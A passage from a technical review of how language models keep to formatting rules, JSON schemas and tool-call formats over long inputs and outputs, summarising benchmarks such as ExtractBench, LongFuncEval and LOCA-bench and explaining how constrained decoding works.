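None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That doesn't prove there was no effect, so McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. They favored no effect by about ten to one for file size and nearly twenty to one for the contradictory rule. They gave no such support for position or the number of files, where the experiment makes effects of more than about 6 points unlikely but doesn't rule out smaller ones.

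The file-size result is reassuring for ordinary projects, but it doesn't contradict the findings on competing rules, because McMillan checked one simple rule that the agent could follow whatever else the file contained. The position test used files of only about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, so it can't show what happens to a rule in the middle of a very long context.

The coding task made a much larger difference than the file. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics page and to 45.1% when it reorganised a sidebar, although both tasks required a similar number of functions. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing existing code, but McMillan can't tell from one task whether that caused the difference.

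### Long answers

A test can separate the effect of a long answer from that of a long input by keeping the prompt the same and lengthening only the answer.

According to Kutomanov, the early benchmark LongGenBench (2024) asked models to write a diary with an entry for every day or week of a year, or to describe a skyscraper floor by floor. Seven requirements each specified a fact to include in a particular place, such as a birthday in the entry for 29 June. Compliance dropped noticeably after about 4,000 tokens of output and kept falling as output approached 16,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B met 24% of the requirements in answers of that length.

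At 32,000 tokens, models also failed to finish their outputs. Qwen2-72B wrote 66.2% of the required parts, compared with 94.3% in the shorter version. A missing entry also breaks any requirement to include a fact in it, so some of the broken requirements at that length are due to missing text.

Another benchmark with the same name, *LongGenBench* (2024), requires models to answer many questions in one response. GPT-4o's accuracy on common-sense questions was 77.9%, compared with a baseline of 85.8%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell by less than 2 points. Adding questions lengthens both the input and the output, so this test separates their effects less clearly. The models tested in both benchmarks are now old.

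Two tests from 2025 used newer models. *LIFEBench* asked 16 models for texts of exactly 16,384 or 32,768 words. No model scored above 30 for length, and only two scored above 10. Nearly all did well when the number was an upper limit, but a text that is far too short also passes that test. *LongWeave* found that long outputs got much worse when the input was also long, especially in tasks such as writing a news article from lengthy material under detailed guidelines. Those inputs may also have been harder to use, so length may not be the only cause.

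McMillan measured an average decline in current coding agents' compliance from one function to the next, but the trend varied widely between tasks. The odds of compliance fell by 17% per function in the analytics task and by 4.5% in the sidebar task, while the login task showed no detectable overall trend.

Within the analytics task, the trend also depended on the type of file. In files for interface components, the share of functions with the comment fell from 98% among the first three functions of a session to 14% from the sixteenth on. In files for pages and layouts, it stayed high. If output length were the only cause, the share should have fallen in both types of file. The agent may have been more likely to skip the comment in certain kinds of function, which happened to come later.

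An agent that follows a rule about two-thirds of the time will rarely follow it for a whole session, even if its compliance never declines. McMillan's totals imply that the agent left out at least one comment in about 98% of the sessions on the three longer tasks. A developer who relies on such a comment in every function needs a program to check for it.

### A second task in the same answer

A model can also break a formatting rule because it has another task to do. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, compares this to failures of prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later. In each prompt, Mittal requested a piece of writing with one formatting rule, such as an essay in capital letters. Mittal then added a second task and used a program to check whether the response still followed the rule. The table shows the compliance rate for three models, all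 from before 2026.

| Added task | Input tokens (mean) | Output tokens (mean) | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 538 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One trivia question | 98 | 558 | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One maths problem | 139 | 624 | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five maths problems | 393 | 1,150 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Summary of a news article | 892 | 629 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

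All of these contexts are very short, yet models still broke the format. The news article added the most input, but the five maths problems added the most output and led to the lowest compliance in all three models. This fits the idea that a long answer reduces compliance more than a long input does. However, the maths problems also require more work, and the five-problem results come from a smaller sample.

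Compliance fell most for rules that apply only at the end of an answer. When Mittal added one maths problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with bans on certain words hardly fell. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas the model must produce the closing phrase after writing hundreds of tokens about something else. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so one prompt accounts for about 17 points.

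The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. The closing phrase was part of the original writing task, and the maths problem came afterwards. A model could end its essay with the right phrase, solve the problem below it and still fail, because the checker looked for the phrase at the end of the whole response. The same ambiguity could affect a required number of bullet points or a response entirely in JSON, which some models also did badly on. A ban on a word depends less on where the essay ends.

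Mittal also reports that formatting rules made the models worse at the added task. The largest drop was in o4-mini's maths accuracy, from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a formatting rule with three problems and a rule. Mittal capped responses at 2,048 tokens, including o4-mini's hidden reasoning, so the model may have run out of tokens. Its accuracy was higher, at 54%, with five problems, which would be unexpected if the workload were the main cause.

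A different prompt brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. It stated the rule under a heading in capital letters, gave the task and ended with a sentence telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. The improvement can't be credited to this reminder alone, because Mittal had also removed the original writing task, which made the answers shorter and made it clear that the rule applied to the whole response.

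In another experiment, Mittal gave models one, two, three or five rules at once and compared prompts with and without the final reminder. This is a fairer test of the reminder, and the average gain was much smaller: 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, though with only ten prompts per condition, much of that range may be due to chance. The reminder was general and didn't restate any of the rules. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each rule, which would be closer to the full repetition that helped in the 20-turn dialogue test.

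## JSON schemas and constrained decoding on long documents

Software can enforce some formatting rules by blocking any output that breaks them, so these rules don't have to depend on the model's compliance. A JSON schema is a list of such rules, which specify a record's fields, their types and which ones are required. Companies use schemas to turn contracts and reports into database records, so a model often has to read a long document and then write a long answer in a rigid format.

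### Filling 369 fields from a company filing

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 35 PDF documents of five types, with one schema for each type. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors. The prompt contained the schema and asked for only JSON.

An output was valid if it parsed and matched the schema, and an invalid output scored zero on every field. Each field in a valid output had its own test. For example, identifiers had to match exactly, amounts of money had to be within a small tolerance, and a judge model graded free text.

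| Documents | Number | Pages (mean) | Fields in schema | Tokens in correct answer (mean) | Valid outputs | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 5 | 3 | 12 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 10 | 137 | 13 | 883 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 6 | 42 | 16 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 7 | 3 | 31 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Company filings | 7 | 60 | 369 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

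No model produced a valid record for any of the filings, which were quarterly reports from companies such as Nike and Cisco. But this result is a poor measure of how well the models had read the filings. Of the 42 attempts, 20 failed because of a trailing comma, which is a comma after the last item in a list or record. JavaScript allows trailing commas but strict JSON does not, so a more tolerant parser might have accepted some of these records. In another 19 attempts the model returned nothing, and Ferguson and colleagues don't establish why.

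A valid record can also be mostly wrong. The sports results had the highest validity but a very low score, partly because a nested list of athletes counts as one field, which can fail even if most of its values are right.

### Separating document, schema and output length

Document length alone did not break the format. The credit agreements were by far the longest documents, and the four OpenAI and Google models produced valid output for all ten. The Claude models failed on all ten before writing anything. Anthropic's API rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. One agreement had only 97 pages, but it came to about 246,000 tokens by Ferguson and colleagues' count, so it probably accounts for the one context-length error they recorded for each Claude model.

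The effects of schema size and output length are harder to separate, and the paper names each as the dominant predictor of failure in different places. The best comparison is between research papers and filings, whose correct answers have about the same average length. Validity was 39% for research papers, which have a 16-field schema, and 0% for filings, which have a 369-field schema. This suggests that schema size matters independently of output length.

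The average for research papers is misleading because one 144-page survey needed about 91,000 tokens of output, mostly for its references, while three of the six papers needed fewer than 8,000. A typical paper therefore needed much less output than a filing.

The figure for filings is also uncertain, because a second table in the paper lists the answers for filings as only about 2,900 tokens long. That would allow about two tokens for each of a filing's roughly 1,300 values, with hardly any left for field names and brackets. The larger figure is probably closer to the length a model has to write.

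The benchmark can't settle the question because it has five schemas, only one of which has more than 31 fields. A better test would keep the output length constant and vary the number of distinct fields.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding should make a trailing comma impossible. Suppose a schema requires the fields "company" (text), "quarter" (Q1, Q2, Q3 or Q4) and "revenue" (a whole number). The software first compiles the schema into a grammar, which describes every legal output. Here the grammar allows an opening brace, the three field names in order, each with a legal value, and a closing brace.

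Generation then repeats the same steps for every token, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out as an algorithm:

1. From the output so far, the constraint engine works out which tokens the grammar allows next.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The engine sets the probability of each illegal token to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
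4. The software samples a token from the remaining ones and adds it to the output.

For example, when the model reaches the value of "quarter", it may assign 50% probability to "Q2", 10% to "Q3" and 40% to words such as "second". The engine removes those words, so "Q2" rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and "Q3" to 17%. After the revenue figure, the grammar allows only another digit or the closing brace (and perhaps a space), so the model can't add a comma or stop before the closing brace.

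A completed output therefore parses and matches the schema if the engine implements the schema correctly. The values may still be wrong, because the engine has no information about the company's real revenue. Similarly, if the schema had a field for the speaker's role, the engine would accept any role on the list.

Constrained decoding can introduce an error when it blocks a token. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that is about to write "89,000". If the decoding engine blocks the comma, the model may write "890000" instead, which is a valid number but ten times too large.

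According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs*, the company's structured-output mode always produces output that matches the schema. OpenAI's older JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists some exceptions. If Claude refuses a request, it returns the refusal instead of the record. If the output reaches its token limit, the record may be incomplete, a particular risk with long records. Claude may also change the capitalisation of a value from a fixed list. The response then completes normally, with no sign of an error, but a program that compares the value exactly will find no match.

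Anthropic's engine doesn't support some common schema rules, such as a minimum value or a maximum text length. Anthropic's programming libraries usually move such a rule from the schema into the field's description, where the model may still follow it but the engine doesn't enforce it. Some of the libraries also check the finished response against the original schema.

### Schemas that the engines reject

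The number of rules an engine supports matters a lot in practice. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on nearly 10,000 schemas from real software. OpenAI's service accepted 89% of a set of function-call schemas but only 9% of schemas with 100 to 500 fields. It produced valid output for nearly every schema it accepted.

Guidance, an open-source engine, accepted 60% of the large schemas and produced valid output for 41%, using a very small Llama model. Without constraints, the same model produced valid output for 13%. Guidance did best overall, but the project behind it also hosts the benchmark, and the results date from early 2025.

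An engine can also accept a schema but enforce only part of it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar allowed at least one forbidden output in 38 of the 45 feature categories. A developer who trusts the engine's guarantee and doesn't validate the output would miss these errors.

Large schemas remain a problem for the providers. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types per request, including those in any tool schemas it enforces the same way. Each optional field can roughly double part of the grammar, because the engine has to allow for records with and without it. A schema within these limits may still be too complex to compile.

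Google warns that its API may reject very large or deeply nested schemas but doesn't give a threshold. A developer complains about this in a post on Google's forum, *Please document allowed schema complexity*. According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, its models now support recursive schemas, in which a record can contain further records of the same type. Anthropic doesn't support these, so a schema that works with one provider may fail with another.

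### Lower validity with structured-output modes

Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 runs with the providers' structured-output modes. They expected the modes to remove the trailing commas and unfinished records, but the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. The table breaks down the totals by where the change occurred.

| Documents and models | Valid outputs with schema in prompt | Valid outputs in structured-output mode |
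|---|---|---|
| Résumés, all models | 26 | 0 |
| Other documents, Claude models | 17 | 10 |
| Other documents, OpenAI and Google models | 64 | 67 |
| Total | 107 | 77 |

All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which accounts for 26 of the 30 lost outputs. The Claude models also lost all seven of their valid outputs for research papers, and Ferguson and colleagues again point to Anthropic's restrictions on schemas. The OpenAI and Google models did slightly better than before on everything else. The fall in validity therefore results mostly from which schemas the services accept, and is not evidence that blocking tokens makes a model write worse JSON.

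For research papers, the modes raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 6% to 51% and GPT-5 from 0% to 32%. The paper reports an overall score of 14.7% for research papers with the modes on, but the six models' scores average 24.5%, higher than the 20.8% without them.

Ferguson and colleagues also suggest that tracking the grammar over thousands of tokens may compete with the model's attention to the document. This is unlikely to be literally true, because a separate program tracks the grammar. But blocking tokens that violate the grammar could still do indirect harm by forcing the model to continue from a token it would rarely have chosen.

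The paper's evidence is that GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. The scores of the other three models that could read the agreements changed by less than 4 points, and two of them improved. Invalid outputs, rather than lower accuracy, might explain GPT-5's drop. With the schema in the prompt, it got about 11 fields right per agreement, so two invalid outputs would lower its score by about the same amount. The paper doesn't report how many of these outputs were valid.

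A third suggestion is that a struggling model can skip part of a record in prompt mode but has to write every required field under constrained decoding, which could push a long record past its token limit. In this benchmark, though, skipping a required field would not have helped, because the record would have been invalid.

The filings stayed at 0%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the services rejected the 369-field schema or the models failed while filling it in, so it is unknown whether constrained decoding would have fixed the records with trailing commas.

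*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of constrained decoding more directly, though on short tasks. Six open-weight models answered questions in maths, science and logic, first freely, then with a request for a format such as JSON or XML, and then with the same request plus constrained decoding. The request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. There was a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and it came from constrained decoding alone in only three of them.

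Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 80.1% of school maths problems without it and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the engine.

When Lee and colleagues enforced an XML grammar on GPT-5.4 nano, its maths accuracy dropped by 59 points, and it often wrote a placeholder instead of the answer. Enforcing JSON did not cause this problem, possibly because OpenAI had trained the model mainly on JSON.

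### Required structure and reasoning

Asking a model for structured output might make it reason less well, even if blocking tokens does little harm. Researchers have argued about this since 2024, when one group reported large losses and a critic blamed the group's prompts and schemas. Lee and colleagues found that a format request lowered the average accuracy of every open-weight model they tested. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average.

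*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a loss of 36 points for the same Haiku model. Fan compared three prompts on 100 hard competition maths problems. The first told the model only to think step by step, the second asked for a detailed analysis in prose, and the third asked for much the same analysis as a JSON record with many fields. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
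|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Most of Haiku's loss came from a 2,048-token response limit, which cut off 49% of the JSON records. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's score rose to 84.0%.

The size of the schema mattered too. With a short schema that had only a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku did at least as well as with free text. Lee and colleagues' schemas also had only these two fields, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

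GPT-4o mini's loss had a different cause. The model never reached the token limit, and raising the limit hardly helped. Fan argues that a weaker model lacks the capacity to solve a hard problem and maintain a complicated record at the same time. The results fit this explanation, but Fan had no access to the models' internals.

It is less clear how far the loss depends on a model's strength. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate with free text, so that accuracy alone doesn't predict which models will show the loss. Fan points out that on problems both models solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku needed 665. Haiku's "capacity" therefore depended largely on how many tokens it had for the answer.

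Sonnet's apparent resistance to the large schema is also doubtful. It scored 93% with that schema in the original batch, but 60% and 63% in two later repeats. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. If the repeats are right, a large schema can lower strong models' scores as much as weak models' scores.

Fan also tested the more powerful Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems that may be due to chance.

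Leaving a field out of a schema can reduce accuracy more than adding one. GPT-4o solved 17% of the problems when the schema had room only for the answer, and 59% when it also had a field for reasoning.

Both studies found that models do better when they reason first and format afterwards. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's score from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o mini's from 37% to 57%. Lee and colleagues used a separate request for the formatting, which improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. This used roughly twice as many tokens.

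These studies can't explain the failures on company filings, because their inputs were short and their tasks needed reasoning more than extraction. Fan also didn't test constrained decoding that enforces a schema. The studies do show that a large schema can hurt performance even in a very short context, so a test with long documents needs a short-document baseline.

### Schema descriptions as instructions

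Each field in a schema can have a description, which the model reads along with its other instructions, though developers often treat it as a note about the data. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) tested how much the descriptions influence the answer.

Models had to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories according to the order of claim and reason. The categories had meaningless names such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model needed the definitions to do better than chance (25%). Lin put the definitions in the schema, in the system prompt, or in both, with the schema's definitions swapped so that each was wrong. In a further test, the schema had the right definitions and required a reasoning field before the label. The table shows accuracy in percent for models with their built-in reasoning mode off.

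| Model | Schema only | System prompt only | Right in system prompt, wrong in schema | Schema with reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | – |

Haiku's 7.1% is far below chance, so it must often have followed the wrong definitions in the schema. GPT-5.5 scored perfectly with the definitions in either place alone but lost 27 points when the two sets disagreed, so a test without a conflict would have missed this weakness.

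A developer who updates a definition in the system prompt but forgets the copy in the schema could therefore get wrong labels in valid records. Lin's test was extreme because every description was wrong, and it involved only one field. Further trials with several fields showed no reliable effect of placement.

The reasoning field raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points for the models that had room to improve. Lin didn't test this field with the definitions in the system prompt, so the gain probably comes more from reasoning before answering than from putting the definitions in a schema.

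This remedy depends on the order of the fields. Anthropic's engine writes all required fields before any optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required label, too late to influence it. Anthropic also warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

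## Tool calls with large catalogues and long histories

An agent often has many tools, each with its own schema, and many harnesses load all the tool definitions into the context before the user's first message. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that PayPal's tool definitions took up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token window. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the definitions of 120 networking tools took up more than 166,000 tokens for two Qwen models and about 56,000 with a more efficient tokenizer.

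For each tool call, the model has to pick the right tool, copy its name exactly and fill in values that may have appeared many turns earlier. Each call also lengthens the history.

### Catalogues of 49 to 741 tools

The IBM Research study *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) tested longer catalogues, tool results and conversations in separate experiments. The catalogue experiment used 858 requests from a public benchmark and combined the tool each request needed with random tools from other requests. The catalogues ranged from about 8,000 tokens (49 tools) to 120,000 (741 tools), and the right tool's position in the list also varied. A program parsed each call and compared the function name and arguments with the correct ones.

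The table shows accuracy on the simplest set of requests. The middle column covers all catalogue sizes, with the right tool near the start of the list. The last column covers only the largest catalogue, with the right tool in different positions.

| Model | Best and worst accuracy across sizes (%) | Range across positions at 120,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94, 83 | 74–83 |
| QwQ-32B | 91, 45 | 14–45 |
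| ToolACE-8B | 92, 28 | 28–71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93, 22 | 19–32 |
| BitAgent-8B | 92, 12 | 12–57 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 81, 9 | 8–18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86, 9 | 9–17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92, 2 | 2–40 |
| Mistral Large | 94, 0 | – |

Mistral Large has no value in the last column because the paper's tables are inconsistent with each other. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

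Accuracy varied with the tool's position even in catalogues of the same size. ToolACE-8B made the right call 71% of the time with the tool in its best position and 28% in its worst. ToolACE, BitAgent and the larger Llama did better with the tool near the end of a long list, while Granite did worst with it in the middle. On another set of requests, GPT-4o improved by about 21 points with a larger catalogue. Kate and colleagues mention this exception but don't explain it.

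The experiment lengthened the context only by adding tools, so it doesn't separate the effects of more tokens and more tools. Padding the catalogue with ordinary prose would have shown whether the models struggled with the longer context or with choosing among more tools.

### Long results and long conversations

In the second experiment, Kate and colleagues asked 566 questions about JSON results from a travel booking service. They lengthened each result from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens by appending records. In the third experiment, a fact appeared near the start of a conversation, such as the location of an office, and the user later made a request that depended on it, such as asking for the weather there. The fact was either in the user's message or in a JSON tool result. The table gives accuracy in percent.

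| Model | Long tool result (highest, lowest) | Fact in user's message (10,000 → 80,000 tokens) | Fact in tool result (10,000 → 80,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69, 64 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74, 35 | 96 → 99 | 38 → 19 |
| Mistral Large | 72, 6 | – | – |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 57, 39 | 15 → 5 | 82 → 4 |
| ToolACE-8B | 50, 15 | 24 → 10 | 91 → 29 |
| BitAgent-8B | 50, 6 | 49 → 28 | 87 → 32 |
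| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 47, 17 | 40 → 10 | 23 → 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21, 10 | 10 → 24 | 22 → 10 |

Accuracy generally fell as tool results grew longer. The smaller Llama was an exception, because with shorter results it often wrote JSON when the question called for a plain answer. In an 80,000-token result, every model did better on a question about the eighth record than on one about the first.

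Some of these questions also became harder as the result grew. Finding the cheapest rental car requires comparing every price, so each added car means more work, while finding one car's cleanliness rating still requires only that car's record. GPT-4o lost 10% to 20% on questions that required filtering or calculation, compared with 7% on average.

The abstract reports losses of 13% to 40% for long conversations, which doesn't match the table, where Granite fell from 82% to 4% and the larger Llama stayed above 95% when the fact was in the user's message. The Llama result shows that a model can retrieve an argument from the beginning of an 80,000-token conversation. The same model scored much lower when the fact was in a JSON result, even at 10,000 tokens, which suggests that the form of the information mattered more to it than how far back the information was.

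### Malformed calls, invented functions and wrong arguments

Kate and colleagues describe three common errors with large catalogues: output that doesn't parse as a call, a call to the wrong function, and a call to the right function with wrong arguments. They don't give counts for each. Weaker models mostly produced malformed output, while stronger models usually got the format right but made mistakes in function names and argument values. With small catalogues, the typical error was a wrong argument.

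Mistral Large stopped making usable calls at the largest size, where inputs came to about 127,000 tokens. When the user asked for the area of a triangle, it explained the formula and gave the correct area without calling the tool. When asked for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15, it wrote more than 120 numbered subtractions until its output broke off after 3,372 tokens. If the model had the 131,072-token window that Kate and colleagues give for several of their models, the input alone filled 97% of it, so being close to the limit may have contributed.

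In another case, the model returned the definition of a tool called "prime_factors", when the correct tool was "get_prime_factors". The model may have found the wrong name in the catalogue rather than invented it. Kate and colleagues pooled tools from many requests and removed only those with identical names, so the catalogue could have contained several tools for the same job. A call to one of the others would have counted as an error.

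Newer models also omit calls. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, the model called no tool for 8% of requests, and this rose to 19% as tool schemas filled more of the context. It also chose wrong tools and wrote malformed calls more often. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of dialogues with follow-up requests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS was supposed to end each subtask by calling a tool named "finish". In 56.1% of its dialogues it wrote the answer as plain text instead, which left the subtask open.

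Constrained decoding could prevent most malformed calls and invented names, but not a valid call to the wrong tool. It also doesn't force the model to call a tool unless the harness requires a call at that point.

### Agents in a growing environment

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested more recent models on whole tasks rather than single calls. They adapted 15 tasks, such as finding exam dates on a course website and in emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. They kept the instruction and tools the same but varied the number of courses, emails or products, so that an agent needed to read between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens of tool results. Each model had 75 runs at each size, and a script checked the final state of the files and databases. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

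| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

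A full context window explains only part of the loss of accuracy. With 128,000 tokens to read, the runs of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were on average much longer than their context windows, so the harness dropped the oldest text. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini also lost much of their accuracy, even though GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens in a window of 400,000 and Gemini's averaged 101,000 in a window of about a million.

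The amount of work also grew. A university with more courses has more exams to enter, and one wrong row makes the whole run a failure. An agent unaffected by context length would probably still do worse in the larger environments, so the table overstates the effect of length.

Zeng and colleagues read the transcripts and found several kinds of failure that were rare in small environments. In one run, the agent had to find all products that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found no match and stopped. In another, it made up column names for a results file, despite an instruction to keep the existing ones. In a third, it read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. All of these can happen without an invalid tool call, so the tools would report no error. The paper doesn't say how common each kind was.

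The number of tool calls the agents made also stopped increasing with the size of the environment once there were about 96,000 tokens to read. With 128,000 tokens of relevant material, Gemini's average run was shorter than the material, which suggests that it often finished without reading everything.

Later systems do much better on this benchmark. *Context as an Environment* (2026) lists a score of 49.3% at 256,000 tokens for MiniMax M3, whose predecessor M2.1 scored 5.3% with the same basic type of agent loop. The paper's own system, Scroll, which uses programs to manage the context of a Qwen3.8-Max model, scored 89.3% at 128,000 tokens and 86.7% at 256,000. Both the model and the software differ from those in the earlier tests, so it is unclear which was responsible for the improvement. But Scroll lost less than 3 points when the environment doubled in size, so the steep declines of early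 2026 were not inevitable.

*ToolTurns* also tested newer models, though in shorter exchanges. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests, 65.4% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. Every model's score fell most at the first follow-up and then stayed roughly level. If the growing history were the main cause, scores should have clearly fallen again at the second follow-up. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, because the judge did not see tool results from earlier requests and may have rejected answers that correctly reused them.

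### Small error rates over many calls

The formula for the chance that a response follows every rule in a list also applies to a run of tool calls. If each call is valid 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of 100 valid calls in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, each call would have to be valid about 99.9% of the time.

Real errors are not independent. A model that misunderstands a calendar tool's date format will probably get it wrong every time it uses that tool. If 100 runs of 100 calls each contain 100 errors in total, 1% of calls are wrong. About 63 runs will contain at least one error if the errors fall at random, but only five will if the errors are concentrated at 20 per run.

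Successes and failures also cluster by task. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 108 tasks across 32 applications, with three attempts per task. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 38.6% of attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded all three times on about 6% of tasks and at least once on 77%. The actual figures were 20.4% and 51.9%, so it usually succeeded on some tasks and usually failed on others.

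An error also doesn't have to ruin a run, because the model can correct a call if the tool returns a message about, say, an unknown parameter. If 1% of calls have errors and the model recovers from nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of calls have errors that it doesn't recover from. The chance of getting through 100 calls without such an error is then 90%, compared with 37% if the model never recovered.

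Whether a model can recover from calling a tool that doesn't exist depends partly on the harness. The agent software that Li, Zhao and colleagues started from ends the run by default after such a call. They changed it to return the error to the model, so the model lost a turn instead of the whole task.

Li, Zhao and colleagues counted invented tool names and execution errors, which occur while a tool is running, for example because of a wrong parameter or a missing file. Every model caused some execution errors, but models that caused more did not have clearly lower success rates. The researchers suggest that the error messages may help a model learn how a tool works. Invented names seemed to do more harm, and the leading models produced few of them.

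For most models, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. This doesn't prove that the errors caused the failures, since a difficult task can cause both.

The model gets no error message when it makes a valid call with the wrong customer number or leaves out a call it should have made. In one Tool Decathlon run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to copy tasks from a software project into a planning page, which ended up with 91 rows instead of 116. Stronger models make fewer format errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors is likely to be the kind that produces no message. The 37% calculation is more accurate for these errors because nothing prompts the model to correct them.

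### Context length against task depth

The coding benchmark *ProgramDistill* tests more directly whether long contexts cause failures. Its agents restore missing features in a web application by comparing it with a working copy. When the task went from one missing feature (depth 1) to eight that depend on each other (depth 8), the average success rate of nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, and the median prompt at each step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens.

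To separate the two, the researchers grouped runs by average prompt size. The table shows the success rate in percent at some depths.

| Average prompt per step | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6 | 77.1 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 24.2 |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0 | 58.9 | 39.5 | 30.1 | 22.5 |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5 | 68.8 | 33.3 | 25.4 | 23.1 |

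The sharp fall with depth in every row is strong evidence that length alone doesn't cause the decline. This is consistent with the padding experiment described earlier, in which extra text lowered agents' scores but didn't make them fall faster as tasks grew.

The table doesn't rule out an effect of length, though. At most depths, runs with longer prompts did worse, and at depth 1 the gap between the shortest and longest groups was 28 points. Larger applications may explain some of this, since they are harder to repair and also require more reading, which lengthens the prompt. The correlation between prompt size and success was weak at every depth, between −0.20 and −0.05. Among runs of the same task, it was slightly positive, at 0.11. But those runs came from different models, and GPT-6 Astra, the most successful, also did the most checking, so the positive correlation doesn't show that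 longer prompts help.

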